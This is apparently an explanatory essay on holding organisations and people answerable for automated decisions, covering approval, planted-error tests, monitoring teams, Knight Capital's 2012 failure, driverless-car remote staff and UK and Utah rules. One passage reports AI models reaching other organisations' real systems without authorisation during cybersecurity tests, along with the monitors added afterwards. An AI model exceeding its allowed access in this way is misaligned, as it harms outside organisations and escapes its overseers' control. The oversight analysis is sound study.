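Approval may work better for plans than for permission requests. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to carry out individual actions but 39% of the agent's plans. Plans arrive less often than permission requests and describe the work in terms users can follow. Users can also compare a plan with what they wanted done, which they know without relying on the agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* likewise found that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, but most products ask people to approve raw commands one at a time.

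This is probably the best-supported example of people taking approval seriously, though a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have caught an error. Mitchell and colleagues also point to evidence that experienced developers trust a plan to show what the agent will do, though the agent may not follow it. Someone who approves a plan can fairly answer for it, but they can answer for what the agent then does only if the software stops the agent when it departs from the plan.

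Vaccaro and colleagues' review is consistent with this, since combining people with AI improved results when the AI was no better than the people. Approval is therefore most promising when approvers have information the program lacks. A doctor can get such information by phoning the patient's ward, and a loan officer can get it by asking about a gap in someone's income. In the example of 10,000 claims a day, reviewing the 200 largest for 20 minutes each comes much closer to these conditions than reviewing all 10,000 for four minutes each.

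### Testing approvers with planted errors

An organisation can find out how well its own approvers do by slipping cases with known errors into their work. Mitchell and colleagues call these *canaries*. Suppose an insurer plants 200 wrong decisions and approvers catch 104 of them. The catch rate is 52%, and its standard error is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.035

so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × 0.035, or 7 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 59%. The insurer can't tell it apart from the 53% at which reviewing all 10,000 claims would have paid for itself. It would need nearly 10,000 planted cases to narrow the margin to one point, and this would rarely be worth the effort, because close to the break-even point the two arrangements cost almost the same. The test is much better at detecting a disaster. If approvers had caught 27 of the 200, about the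 rate among Anthropic's testers, no reasonable margin would have saved the process.

The planted errors have to resemble the program's real ones, because approvers will easily spot absurd cases and the insurer will overestimate their catch rate. The insurer should also spread the errors out, for example by planting ten a day over 20 working days. Adding all 200 to one day's claims would disturb the work much more, making errors about three times as common as usual, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. Someone must keep a list of the planted cases and remove them before they take effect.

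The insurer also has to count the correct decisions that the approver rejects, because an approver who rejects everything will catch every planted error. It could do this by including a matching set of decisions known to be correct.

The insurer can use 200 planted cases to assess its review process, but will learn very little about individual approvers. Full review of 10,000 claims a day would take about 83 full-time approvers, so each would see two or three planted cases. An approver who saw two and missed both could easily have been unlucky. Even 50 cases for one person would leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. An organisation that wants to judge individuals needs months of results, and it should tell its staff that it plants errors. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may start using the data for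 performance reviews. Approvers who see the test as a trap may concentrate on spotting the planted cases.

Between tests, ordinary records contain some warning signs.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate near 100% | The program is rarely wrong | Compare it with the program's known error rate |
| Very short review times | The cases are simple | Time a careful colleague on the same files |
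| Times that don't rise with difficulty | The difficult cases only look difficult | Plant errors in the difficult cases |
| No recorded refusals | Too few cases to expect one | Work out how many refusals there should be |

The last row takes some arithmetic. An approver who sees 120 claims a day, 1% of them wrong, and catches 60% of the errors will refuse an average of 0.72 wrong claims a day. About half of all days will therefore pass without a refusal. Only about 3% of five-day weeks will, so a week without refusals justifies a closer look. A perfect approver would approve 99% of these claims, and a manager who demanded a lower rate would be asking them to refuse valid claims.

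Once approvers know that the organisation tracks review times and refusal rates, some will leave files open while doing something else, or refuse harmless cases, to improve their figures. Catching planted errors is harder to fake. Reviewing the planted errors that get through against Gaube and colleagues' conditions for detecting errors also shows what to repair. If the error wasn't visible in the file, the approver needs better evidence. If it was visible and the approver didn't recognise it, the fault may lie in training or workload. If the approver objected but the decision went out anyway, the approver had no real power to refuse it.

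## Making a monitoring team answerable

An insurer can ask an approver why they let a particular refusal through, but it can't fairly ask a monitoring team to explain each of 10,000 daily decisions, because the team never reads most of them. The team should instead answer for noticing problems that its signals reveal, judging how serious they are, stopping the system if necessary and reporting what happened. The organisation has to set a time limit for each of these duties, because otherwise a team that takes three months to find a fault has still done what its job description required.

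In the earlier example, a team checked 500 flagged claims a day and 44 of the day's 100 errors still got through. Thirty of those were in claims that were not flagged, so the team had no chance to catch them. Reviewers saw the other 14 and missed them, but a team that recognises 80% of the errors it sees will miss about 14 of the 70 in the flagged claims. If it missed 40 of the 70, the insurer would have good reason to ask why. A team member who reads a held claim is also doing an approver's job for that claim, and can answer for it on the same terms as any other approver.

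### How many people a fault reaches

When a program develops a fault, the number of decisions affected before someone stops it is

exposure = decisions per hour × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to stop)

The insurer's program makes 10,000 decisions a day, or about 417 an hour. If the team takes six hours in total to stop a fault, about 2,500 people will have received decisions from the faulty program. Not all of them will have been harmed. If the program refuses 10% of claims and the fault affects only refusals, the number is nearer 250.

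| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Stop | Decisions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check a report during the day | 5 h | 45 min | 15 min | 2,500 |
| Hourly alarm, and the person on duty may stop the program | 1 h | 5 min | 15 min | 560 |
| Hourly alarm, but only a manager who is asleep may stop it | 1 h | 6 h | 15 min | 3,000 |
| Nobody on duty from Friday evening to Monday morning | 62 h | 45 min | 15 min | 26,000 |

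An insurer that buys a faster alarm but gives nobody on duty the authority to stop the program can end up worse off than one with a daily report and a manager on site who can stop it. The organisation can also use the formula to work backwards from a limit on harm. If it decides that a fault must never affect more than 400 people, the team has a little under an hour from the start of the fault to stop the program.

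The monitoring team can't answer for harm that is complete before anyone can act, such as an account emptied within milliseconds. Only an automatic limit could have prevented that loss, but the team might still answer for the next thousand accounts if they are emptied the same way.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that its staff could see but didn't know how to stop. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

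A technician installing new code had missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails about the resulting error. Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the missed server kept sending orders for customers' trades that Knight had already completed.

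Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in one account. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, so it depended entirely on people watching it. It also didn't display the limits that staff were supposed to enforce, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the system went on trading, and one attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to them. By the time the orders stopped, about 45 minutes after the opening, Knight had made over 4 million unwanted trades.

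Detection therefore took almost no time once the market was open, and nearly all the exposure came from the time taken to decide what to do and stop the system. If the losses built up evenly, each minute cost about $10 million. It would be hard to blame the technicians for not disconnecting the system when nobody had told them that they could, or in what circumstances they should.

A well-prepared team could have greatly reduced Knight's loss, but only software could have acted fast enough to enforce the account's $2 million limit. Knight hadn't linked that limit to any automatic control. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together, or roughly $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

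The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, already required such software. It makes brokers set limits in advance and reject orders that would exceed them. A broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), although it may hand certain regulatory ones to a customer that is itself a registered broker and better placed to perform them. Even then, the first broker keeps overall responsibility. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight paid $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

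FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists failings that still occur at brokers, including letting a trading venue set a firm's limits without the firm's involvement and relying on a supplier's tool without understanding how it works. Organisations outside finance should also ask whether they control the means of stopping their automated programs. If an insurer's team has to phone the company that built the program and ask it to switch the program off, the insurer doesn't control the stop and can't fairly make its team answer for stopping in time.

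### Signals worth an interruption

Only 70 of the insurer's 500 daily flags mark real errors, so about six in seven are wrong. The flags are still a good way to choose which claims to read, because errors are 14 times as common among flagged claims as among claims in general. But an alarm that sounded for every flag would be very bad, because it would go off about every three minutes, day and night, usually when there was no error.

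People soon learn how far they can trust an alarm. In an experiment James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If the insurer's team did the same and chose flags at random, it would look into 14% of them and come across about 10 of the 70 errors. Reviewers can also dismiss a correct warning they have looked into. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes human reviewers who wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

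Raising the threshold for a flag produces fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Suppose a stricter setting flags 100 claims a day, of which 40 are errors. If the team recognises 80% of those, it stops 32 errors, compared with 56 on the wider list. At the wages and harm per error used earlier, review and remaining harm together cost about $34,700 a day, compared with $25,300 for the wider list. The wider list still costs less as long as the team recognises more than about 53% of the errors in it. So the insurer should measure how carefully its staff read flagged claims before it decides how many to flag.

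A change in totals is usually the better signal for an alarm that interrupts someone. If the program normally refuses 10% of claims, it will refuse about 42 an hour, with a standard deviation of about 6. An alarm set at more than 60 refusals an hour would go off by chance about once a month, and a fault that doubled the refusal rate would almost certainly set it off within an hour.

An hourly check on total refusals would probably miss a fault that affects a small group. Suppose an insurer's program starts refusing half of all claims for one treatment, up from a tenth, and the treatment accounts for 5% of claims. That adds about eight refusals an hour, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Over a day it adds 200, which stands out because the daily standard deviation is only 30. The insurer therefore needs a daily check as well as an hourly one, and separate counts for groups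 it has reason to worry about. Each extra count brings its own false alarms, so the insurer can't count every group separately.

Neither kind of signal reveals errors in claims that were never flagged. The team can estimate how many there are by reading a random sample of those claims. With 30 errors among 9,500 unflagged claims, reading 100 a day would turn up about one error every three days. At that rate, the team would need a few months to tell whether the error rate had doubled.

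### What to log

The signals depend on records of each decision, including the data the program used, the version that was running, the result, and whether anyone intervened. The team also needs records of its own conduct, showing when an alarm went off, when someone opened it, what they decided and when the program stopped. The organisation can then compare those times with the limits it set. Without these records, an investigation after a harm will depend on what people remember.

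The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which the UK kept after leaving, are a useful model because they cover much of this in detail. The governance chapter of the UK version, *General Organisational Requirements*, requires a trading firm to record every material change to its software, including the date, who made it and who approved it. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Knight's staff needed that second kind of record when they were trying to work out what was filling the account.

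### One person in charge of each shift

An organisation that makes "the team" answerable may find that nobody on it feels responsible. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like a seizure over an intercom. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening too. The students were strangers, and the difference is probably smaller among trained colleagues in a control room. But Knight's 97 emails also went to a group, and nobody in it had the job of reading them.

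Every hour the program runs, including any nights and weekends, therefore needs a named duty lead, who doesn't have to be the most senior or most expert person. The lead makes sure that someone looks at each alarm within the stated time, decides whether to stop the program, and briefs the next lead in writing. The lead can answer for those duties, but not for a badly chosen alarm threshold or an understaffed shift, unless they had the power to change it. Holding them responsible for problems they couldn't change would make them another moral crumple zone.

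In the trading rules, *General Organisational Requirements* and *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the chapter on monitoring, require both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor it in real time. The risk staff must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them, since the trader may profit from leaving the algorithm running. A claims manager whose bonus depends on lower costs has a similar conflict of interest and shouldn't be the only person able to halt refusals. The organisation can let either watcher stop the program, without letting the other overrule that decision, so that they don't wait for each other to act.

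The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates gives banks more freedom to choose who monitors their models. A bank may assign this work to the developers, the staff who validate the models or an outside company, provided that it defines the responsibility clearly. If the developers monitor their own model, independent validators must review their reports. If an outside company does the monitoring, the bank must understand the reports and remains responsible for acting on them.

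### A stop that works at three in the morning

The duty lead should be able to stop the program without asking anyone. Restarting it can require a second person, because a short delay usually does less harm in restarting than in stopping. The trading rules also make stopping easier than restarting. After an algorithm has repeated the same strategy a set number of times, the system must automatically disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

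A lead who expects to get in trouble for stopping the program will hesitate to do it. Stopping also creates a backlog, because claims reach the insurer at 417 an hour. A six-hour stop leaves about 2,500 waiting, which would take reviewers about 167 hours at four minutes each. Managers should decide beforehand where those claims go and accept that some stops will prove unnecessary. They should also decide what happens to patients during a stop. If the program controls whether an insurer continues to pay for care, payments have to continue while it is off.

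Judging an alarm can take longer than the time available, so the lead also needs a rule for what to do while still unsure. For example, the insurer could require the lead to stop the program and call the next person up the chain if nobody has explained an alarm within 30 minutes. Other cases should go higher even if they don't seem urgent, such as a second stop for the same cause, a fault that has already harmed someone, or a problem that only the provider can fix. In the UAE, a bank's model oversight committee must discuss every report in which a monitoring measure has passed its limit, so the monitoring staff can't dismiss a breach on their own.

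Some controls only pause an action until a person releases it. FINRA recommends written steps for deciding whether to release it, a recorded reason, and a separate review by a supervisor. Otherwise staff can get into the habit of releasing everything, much as approvers can get into the habit of approving everything.

A stop procedure that hasn't been tested may not work. Under the trading rules, a firm must periodically test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. Once a year it must also test its systems and controls at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Such a test would probably have revealed that Knight's monitoring tool slowed down under heavy trading. FINRA also advises firms to check that an automatic block triggers when an order passes the limit. An insurer could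 run a similar test by feeding the program a batch of made-up claims at night, without warning the team, and timing how long the duty lead takes to stop them.

National authorities can enforce the same detailed rules differently. In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator published a briefing on algorithmic trading that addressed differences in how these authorities supervise firms' controls, governance, testing and outsourcing (ESMA, 2026).

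### Staying alert when nothing happens

Monitoring is hard to do well because it is mostly uneventful. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. In an experiment published in 1948, people watched a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more than a quarter in each later half hour, so most of the decline happened within the first hour.

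Rare events are also easier to miss, even in short tasks. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for tools missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, which is also the insurer's error rate. The studies behind these findings used laboratory tasks with simple signals and volunteers who had nothing at stake, so the exact figures won't apply to a claims department. But the decline over time and the effect of rarity are both well established, and an organisation shouldn't assume its own staff are exempt.

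The most reliable remedy is to stop asking people to watch for anything a machine can measure. Under the trading rules, software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. People then judge the alert, which suits them better than watching a screen. Software can act by itself where even a few seconds would be too long. But somebody has to choose the thresholds, and that person should answer for the choice, because the duty lead who inherits them can't.

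Staff will still have to do some watching, and shorter spells help. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest didn't show the usual decline. Similarly, under EU aviation security rules, airport staff who examine X-ray images of bags should not normally view a continuous flow of images for more than 20 minutes at a time. An insurer could rotate staff between watching totals and reading flagged claims, which costs much less than paying them to rest. Reading claims also helps them keep the knowledge of the work that people lose during long periods of supervision.

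Practice alarms help when real ones are rare. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray stream so that screeners regularly see what they are looking for and supervisors can measure how many they catch. Suppose an insurer's team gets ten alarms a week and only one is real. Adding five drills that also require a full response raises the share of alarms worth acting on from 10% to 40%. Like planted errors, drills have to look real, because staff who can guess when an alarm is probably a drill will respond more slowly. The team must treat every alarm as real until it has completed the response.

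Drills also give the organisation evidence about whether the team can meet its time limits, but the organisation needs to run many of them. A team that responds in time in all 20 of 20 drills could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 60 successful drills, that upper bound falls to about 5%.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars employ remote staff to help when a car gets stuck. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who don't watch the cars continuously, though the public may assume that they are a monitoring team. In February, the company had about 70 of them on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a question, a person answers, and the software can use or reject the advice. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers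 in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based event response team can move a car, and only one that has already stopped.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish two kinds of oversight. In a *handover*, people take over when a system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In *error detection*, they find mistakes and decide whether to override the system. Waymo's remote staff do something like a handover, but they only give advice. They offer little protection when a car's system has high confidence in a wrong decision, because the car then doesn't request help. A remote worker can fairly answer for bad advice, but not for failing to stop a car they weren't watching. The manufacturer may be separately liable to the person the car hits.

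Bad advice from remote staff can have serious consequences. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Yet *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies that responded said their cars would ignore dangerous guidance. Tesla's remote staff can answer for more, including how they drive, because they can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

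None of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff step in, so the number of cars per person is hard to interpret. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* treats Waymo's ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That may well be right, but the ratio is consistent with very different workloads. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each person on duty. One-minute requests would keep staff busy for more than half of each hour if every ride led to one, but for only three or four minutes if one ride in ten did. The difference matters because staff who are usually idle need help staying alert, and busy staff may leave cars waiting at peak times.

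Connection delay also varies. Waymo's typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American offices and 250 to its offices abroad, and May Mobility gave a worst case of 500. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established what delay is safe for remote advice. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. A person needs far longer than that to read a scene and answer, so the connection is probably the smaller part of the delay in giving advice.

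As of March 2026, the United States had no federal standards for the qualifications, location, delay or workload of remote staff who assist autonomous vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Edward J. Markey asked federal safety officials to investigate, and his office announced a forthcoming bill covering qualifications, location, delay and reporting. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule. Inspectors can easily check a required ratio, but it protects passengers only if the operators are watching and can stop the car.

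### When nobody is watching live

AI agents can work unattended for many hours, so monitoring them only afterwards leaves a long time for harm. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The tests were meant to run without an internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. Individual runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, far longer than Knight's 45 minutes, so a team with a live alarm might well have had time to step in.

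No such team was in place for these runs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of records after a test finished. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It identified the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident therefore went undetected for at least 12 weeks. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either.

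The search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in those records that had gone unnoticed since January. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic has since added software that watches for attempts to leave a test environment or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a human, so the first response no longer depends on how quickly somebody reads a message. Anthropic also asks outside testers to monitor their runs continuously and end any that leave the agreed scope. When it tested its new monitors on records of the incidents, the ones that block actions live worked reliably. Some of the monitors that review records afterwards would have missed one incident, because they relied on the model's written reasoning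 that nothing real was at stake. A monitor, like an approver, needs evidence that doesn't come from the system it is checking.

Nobody could fairly blame a duty lead for those 12 weeks, because no lead had a live alarm to answer. The test environment belonged to an outside partner, Irregular, and Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This commitment by the organisation covers the decision to run the tests without anyone watching, a decision no monitoring team had made.

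## Making the organisation answerable for all the harm

Anthropic promised to repair a fault it had already found. Aggregate responsibility also covers harm that nobody has noticed yet. Promising to accept that responsibility means little until the organisation says how it will find, limit and pay for the harm.

An approver who reads every file can catch an error, explain the decision and object to a bad program. Once nobody reviews individual decisions, the organisation has to find other ways to do this. It needs evidence of safety before release, a published harm limit, continuous measurement and a rule for when to stop. It also has to compensate people without asking them to prove that an individual was at fault, give them an explanation and an appeal to a human, and let an independent auditor check its figures.

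### How many clean cases are enough

An insurer with good approvers can manage with a mediocre program, because the approvers will stop some of its errors. Without approvers, every error reaches a patient, so the insurer should know the error rate before it releases the program. It can run the program in the background on real claims while staff still make the decisions, and then compare the program's decisions with theirs.

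If the insurer checks *n* independent cases and the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance of finding no serious harm at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If the insurer tests 3,000 cases and finds no harm, it can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below 1 in 1,000. It needs about 300,000 cases without harm to be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, and more cases if it finds any harm.

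| Serious harms found in the test | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 1,050,000 |

The program in the earlier example would process 300,000 claims in 30 days. Checking each one for four minutes would take 20,000 hours and cost $800,000 at $40 an hour. That is a lot to spend if each mistake costs $500, but not if a mistake can end a patient's care.

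The bound is also too low if the checkers miss serious harms. If they recognise only 60% of them, the bound becomes 3/(0.6*n*) instead of 3/*n*, so finding none in 3,000 cases shows only that the rate is below 1 in 600. Similarity between cases also raises the bound. If the 3,000 claims come from 30 hospitals, with 100 claims each and a correlation of just 0.05 between claims from the same hospital, they carry roughly as much information as 500 independent claims, and the bound rises to about 1 in 170.

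The evidence applies only to the version the insurer tested. After an update, the insurer needs new test cases, at least for the kinds of claim the update could affect.

### A published limit and a rule for stopping

An organisation that chooses its harm limit after seeing the results can always set it slightly above them. Publishing the limit beforehand prevents this and lets outsiders compare it with the actual results. A sensible starting point for the limit is the amount of harm the existing process causes. If the insurer's own staff wrongly refuse 1.5% of claims, a limit of 3% for the program would be hard to defend.

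Measurement has to continue after release because accuracy can fall as the claims change, and no approver is there to find the results odd.

The limit also needs a stopping rule that allows for chance. If the insurer's limit is one serious harm per 100,000 decisions and the program makes 10,000 decisions a day, the limit allows an average of one harm every ten days. Stopping the program at the second harm in a ten-day period would stop it in about one period in four even if the true rate were exactly at the limit. Waiting for the fourth harm would reduce these wrongful stops to about 2% of periods, and would still stop the program in the first ten days about 73% of the time if the true rate were five times the limit. Some events, such as a death that the program probably caused, justify stopping without any statistics.

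The main weakness of such rules is that serious harm is often discovered late. If a patient's decline takes a month to appear in the insurer's records, the program will have made another 300,000 decisions by then. The insurer therefore also needs an earlier signal, such as the share of appeals that succeed.

### Errors that an average hides

A program can stay within its limit on average while treating one group very badly:

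| | Claims a day | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with one rare condition | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 50 | 0.5% |
| All patients | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

An insurer with a 1% limit would report that it had met it, even though patients with the rare condition face an error rate 19 times as high as everyone else's. An approver might have noticed repeated errors in the same kind of file, but a total doesn't show that pattern.

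The limit and the evidence required before release should therefore cover each important group as well as the whole. To show that the rate of serious harm among these patients is below 1 in 1,000, the insurer needs 3,000 cases from that group without serious harm. A random sample would need about 60,000 claims to include that many, so the insurer can review far fewer claims by deliberately choosing extra cases from the group.

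### What the organisation should set aside

Without review, the 10,000-claims example produces 100 errors a day at $500 each. Over a year that comes to

10,000 × 0.01 × $500 × 365 = $18.25 million

An insurer that intends to answer for all the harm should reserve at least this much. Random variation in 36,500 independent errors would move the annual total by only about 1%, so a wrong estimate of the error rate matters far more. If the 1% error rate comes from a test in which 30 out of 3,000 claims were wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.4%, and the right reserve anywhere from about $12 million to $25 million. A sudden fault, like the one in the monitoring example that affected 26,000 decisions over an unwatched weekend, would add another $1.3 million if a tenth of those decisions were wrong.

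The insurer could also put the $18.25 million aside and keep nearly all of it, because few wronged patients may appeal. To answer for all the harm, the insurer has to look for the people harmed. It won't find most of them by reading a random sample of claims, but the sample can reveal a fault, and the insurer can then search its records for every claim that fault affected.

Payment also shouldn't depend on proving that an employee was careless, because if nobody approved the decision, there may be no such employee. IMDA's working group in Singapore thought that strict liability could spare end users and third parties the cost of complicated disputes over fault, but it also warned of moral hazard and of liability with no clear boundary. A voluntary promise can set a boundary by defining in advance which harms the organisation will pay for, though too narrow a definition would leave very little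 covered. Tschider describes how companies already use contract terms to limit their liability and disclaim warranties, so a promise to answer for all the harm is worth checking against the terms of service.

### An explanation, an appeal and an auditor

Compensation doesn't explain why an insurer refused a patient's claim or correct the refusal. Each person harmed also needs the reasons for the decision and a human who can reverse it using evidence that didn't come from the program. This costs much less than reviewing everything. If the program refuses 1,000 claims a day and a fifth of those patients appeal, spending 20 minutes reviewing each appeal costs the insurer about $2,700 a day, a tenth of the cost of full review.

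An auditor is necessary because the organisation that pays for the errors would otherwise also define and count them. The auditor should draw its own sample from the complete records. If an insurer's reported error rate of 1% is correct, an auditor who reads 1,000 random decisions should find about ten errors, and would find 20 or more less than 1% of the time.

### The UK's transfer of responsibility for driving

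The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies much of this to cars in Great Britain. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". The Act makes a company answerable for how such a vehicle drives.

That company is the *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. It must be of good repute and financially sound, and it is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. Some cars will need a person on board who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. That person commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, but becomes responsible again after taking over or ignoring a proper request to do so. A vehicle without a user-in-charge, such as a driverless taxi, needs a licensed operator to detect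 and deal with problems during the journey.

Compensation comes through an older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim without anyone proving fault, and can then recover the money from whoever was liable. The 2024 Act adds the power to fine companies, order them to provide redress, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. It also creates inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, and makes it a crime to hide safety information from the regulator.

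The Act's safety standard is that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This doesn't yet set a limit on harm, because it includes no number or rule for how many crashes would be too many. Ministers have to supply that detail in a statement of safety principles. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and aim to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so the scheme has no record yet of compensating anyone.

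### What the crash data show

The largest body of evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo in the United States. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with the crash rate of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. They counted every crash, regardless of who caused it, and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because serious crashes are rare. By September 2025 the fleet had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction at about 90%.

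A separate study, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims instead of crash reports. It found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers would have. Claims leave out crashes for which nobody sought payment from the driver or operator, but they are closer than crash reports to what a company that accepts responsibility would have to pay.

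Both results are strong, and better data would probably not reverse them. But they don't show whether the cars are as safe as a careful and competent driver, which is the British question, because the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers and is easier to beat. The human figures come from police reports and the company's from federally required reports, which makes minor crashes especially hard to compare. Deaths are too rare to compare reliably yet. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show it was as safe as American drivers, who then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This calculation applies the 3/*n* rule, with *n* as the number of miles driven.

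The low average crash rate also obscured a danger to children getting off school buses, who gain little from fewer crashes elsewhere. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software that December.

### Utah's staged withdrawal of physicians

Doctronic, an AI health company, has a program that renews existing prescriptions for patients in Utah. It asks about symptoms and side effects, checks the patient's records and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. Utah normally requires a licensed prescriber, but the state set some licensing rules aside for 12 months under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and physicians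 were to withdraw in stages. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

| Patients | What the physician does | Form of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 | Reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | In the loop |
| Next 1,000 | Reviews each renewal afterwards | Out of the loop for that renewal |
| All later patients | Reviews 5–10% of renewals each month | Out of the loop |

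The middle stage is a good idea, because a physician who finds a mistake a few days later can still contact a patient who has most of a 90-day supply left. But the samples are small. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no serious harm in 250 patients would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 83, and finding none in all 1,250 would show that it was below about 1 in 417.

The original 250 also covered about 190 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug, so a good average could have hidden a dangerous drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions before it can move to the next stage, and the office must approve the move. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

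The agreement lists the measures that Doctronic must report, such as how often physicians agree with the program, but sets no thresholds it must meet. By contrast, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion Health, another company in the state's scheme, to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The state can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, so patients have no way of knowing what would lead it to stop the pilot.

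Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. The 97% figure favours the program because only disagreements got a second review, which could turn them into agreements. Even 97% would fall below Legion's first pass mark, although the two companies may count agreement differently.

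A disagreement between the program and a physician isn't in itself harm, and physicians also disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that reviewers agreed with the program as often as they agreed among themselves. When the program passed a case to a physician, the physician thought the program was overly cautious 31% of the time, which is the better way to err. After about three months the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but it had no robust evidence of benefits either.

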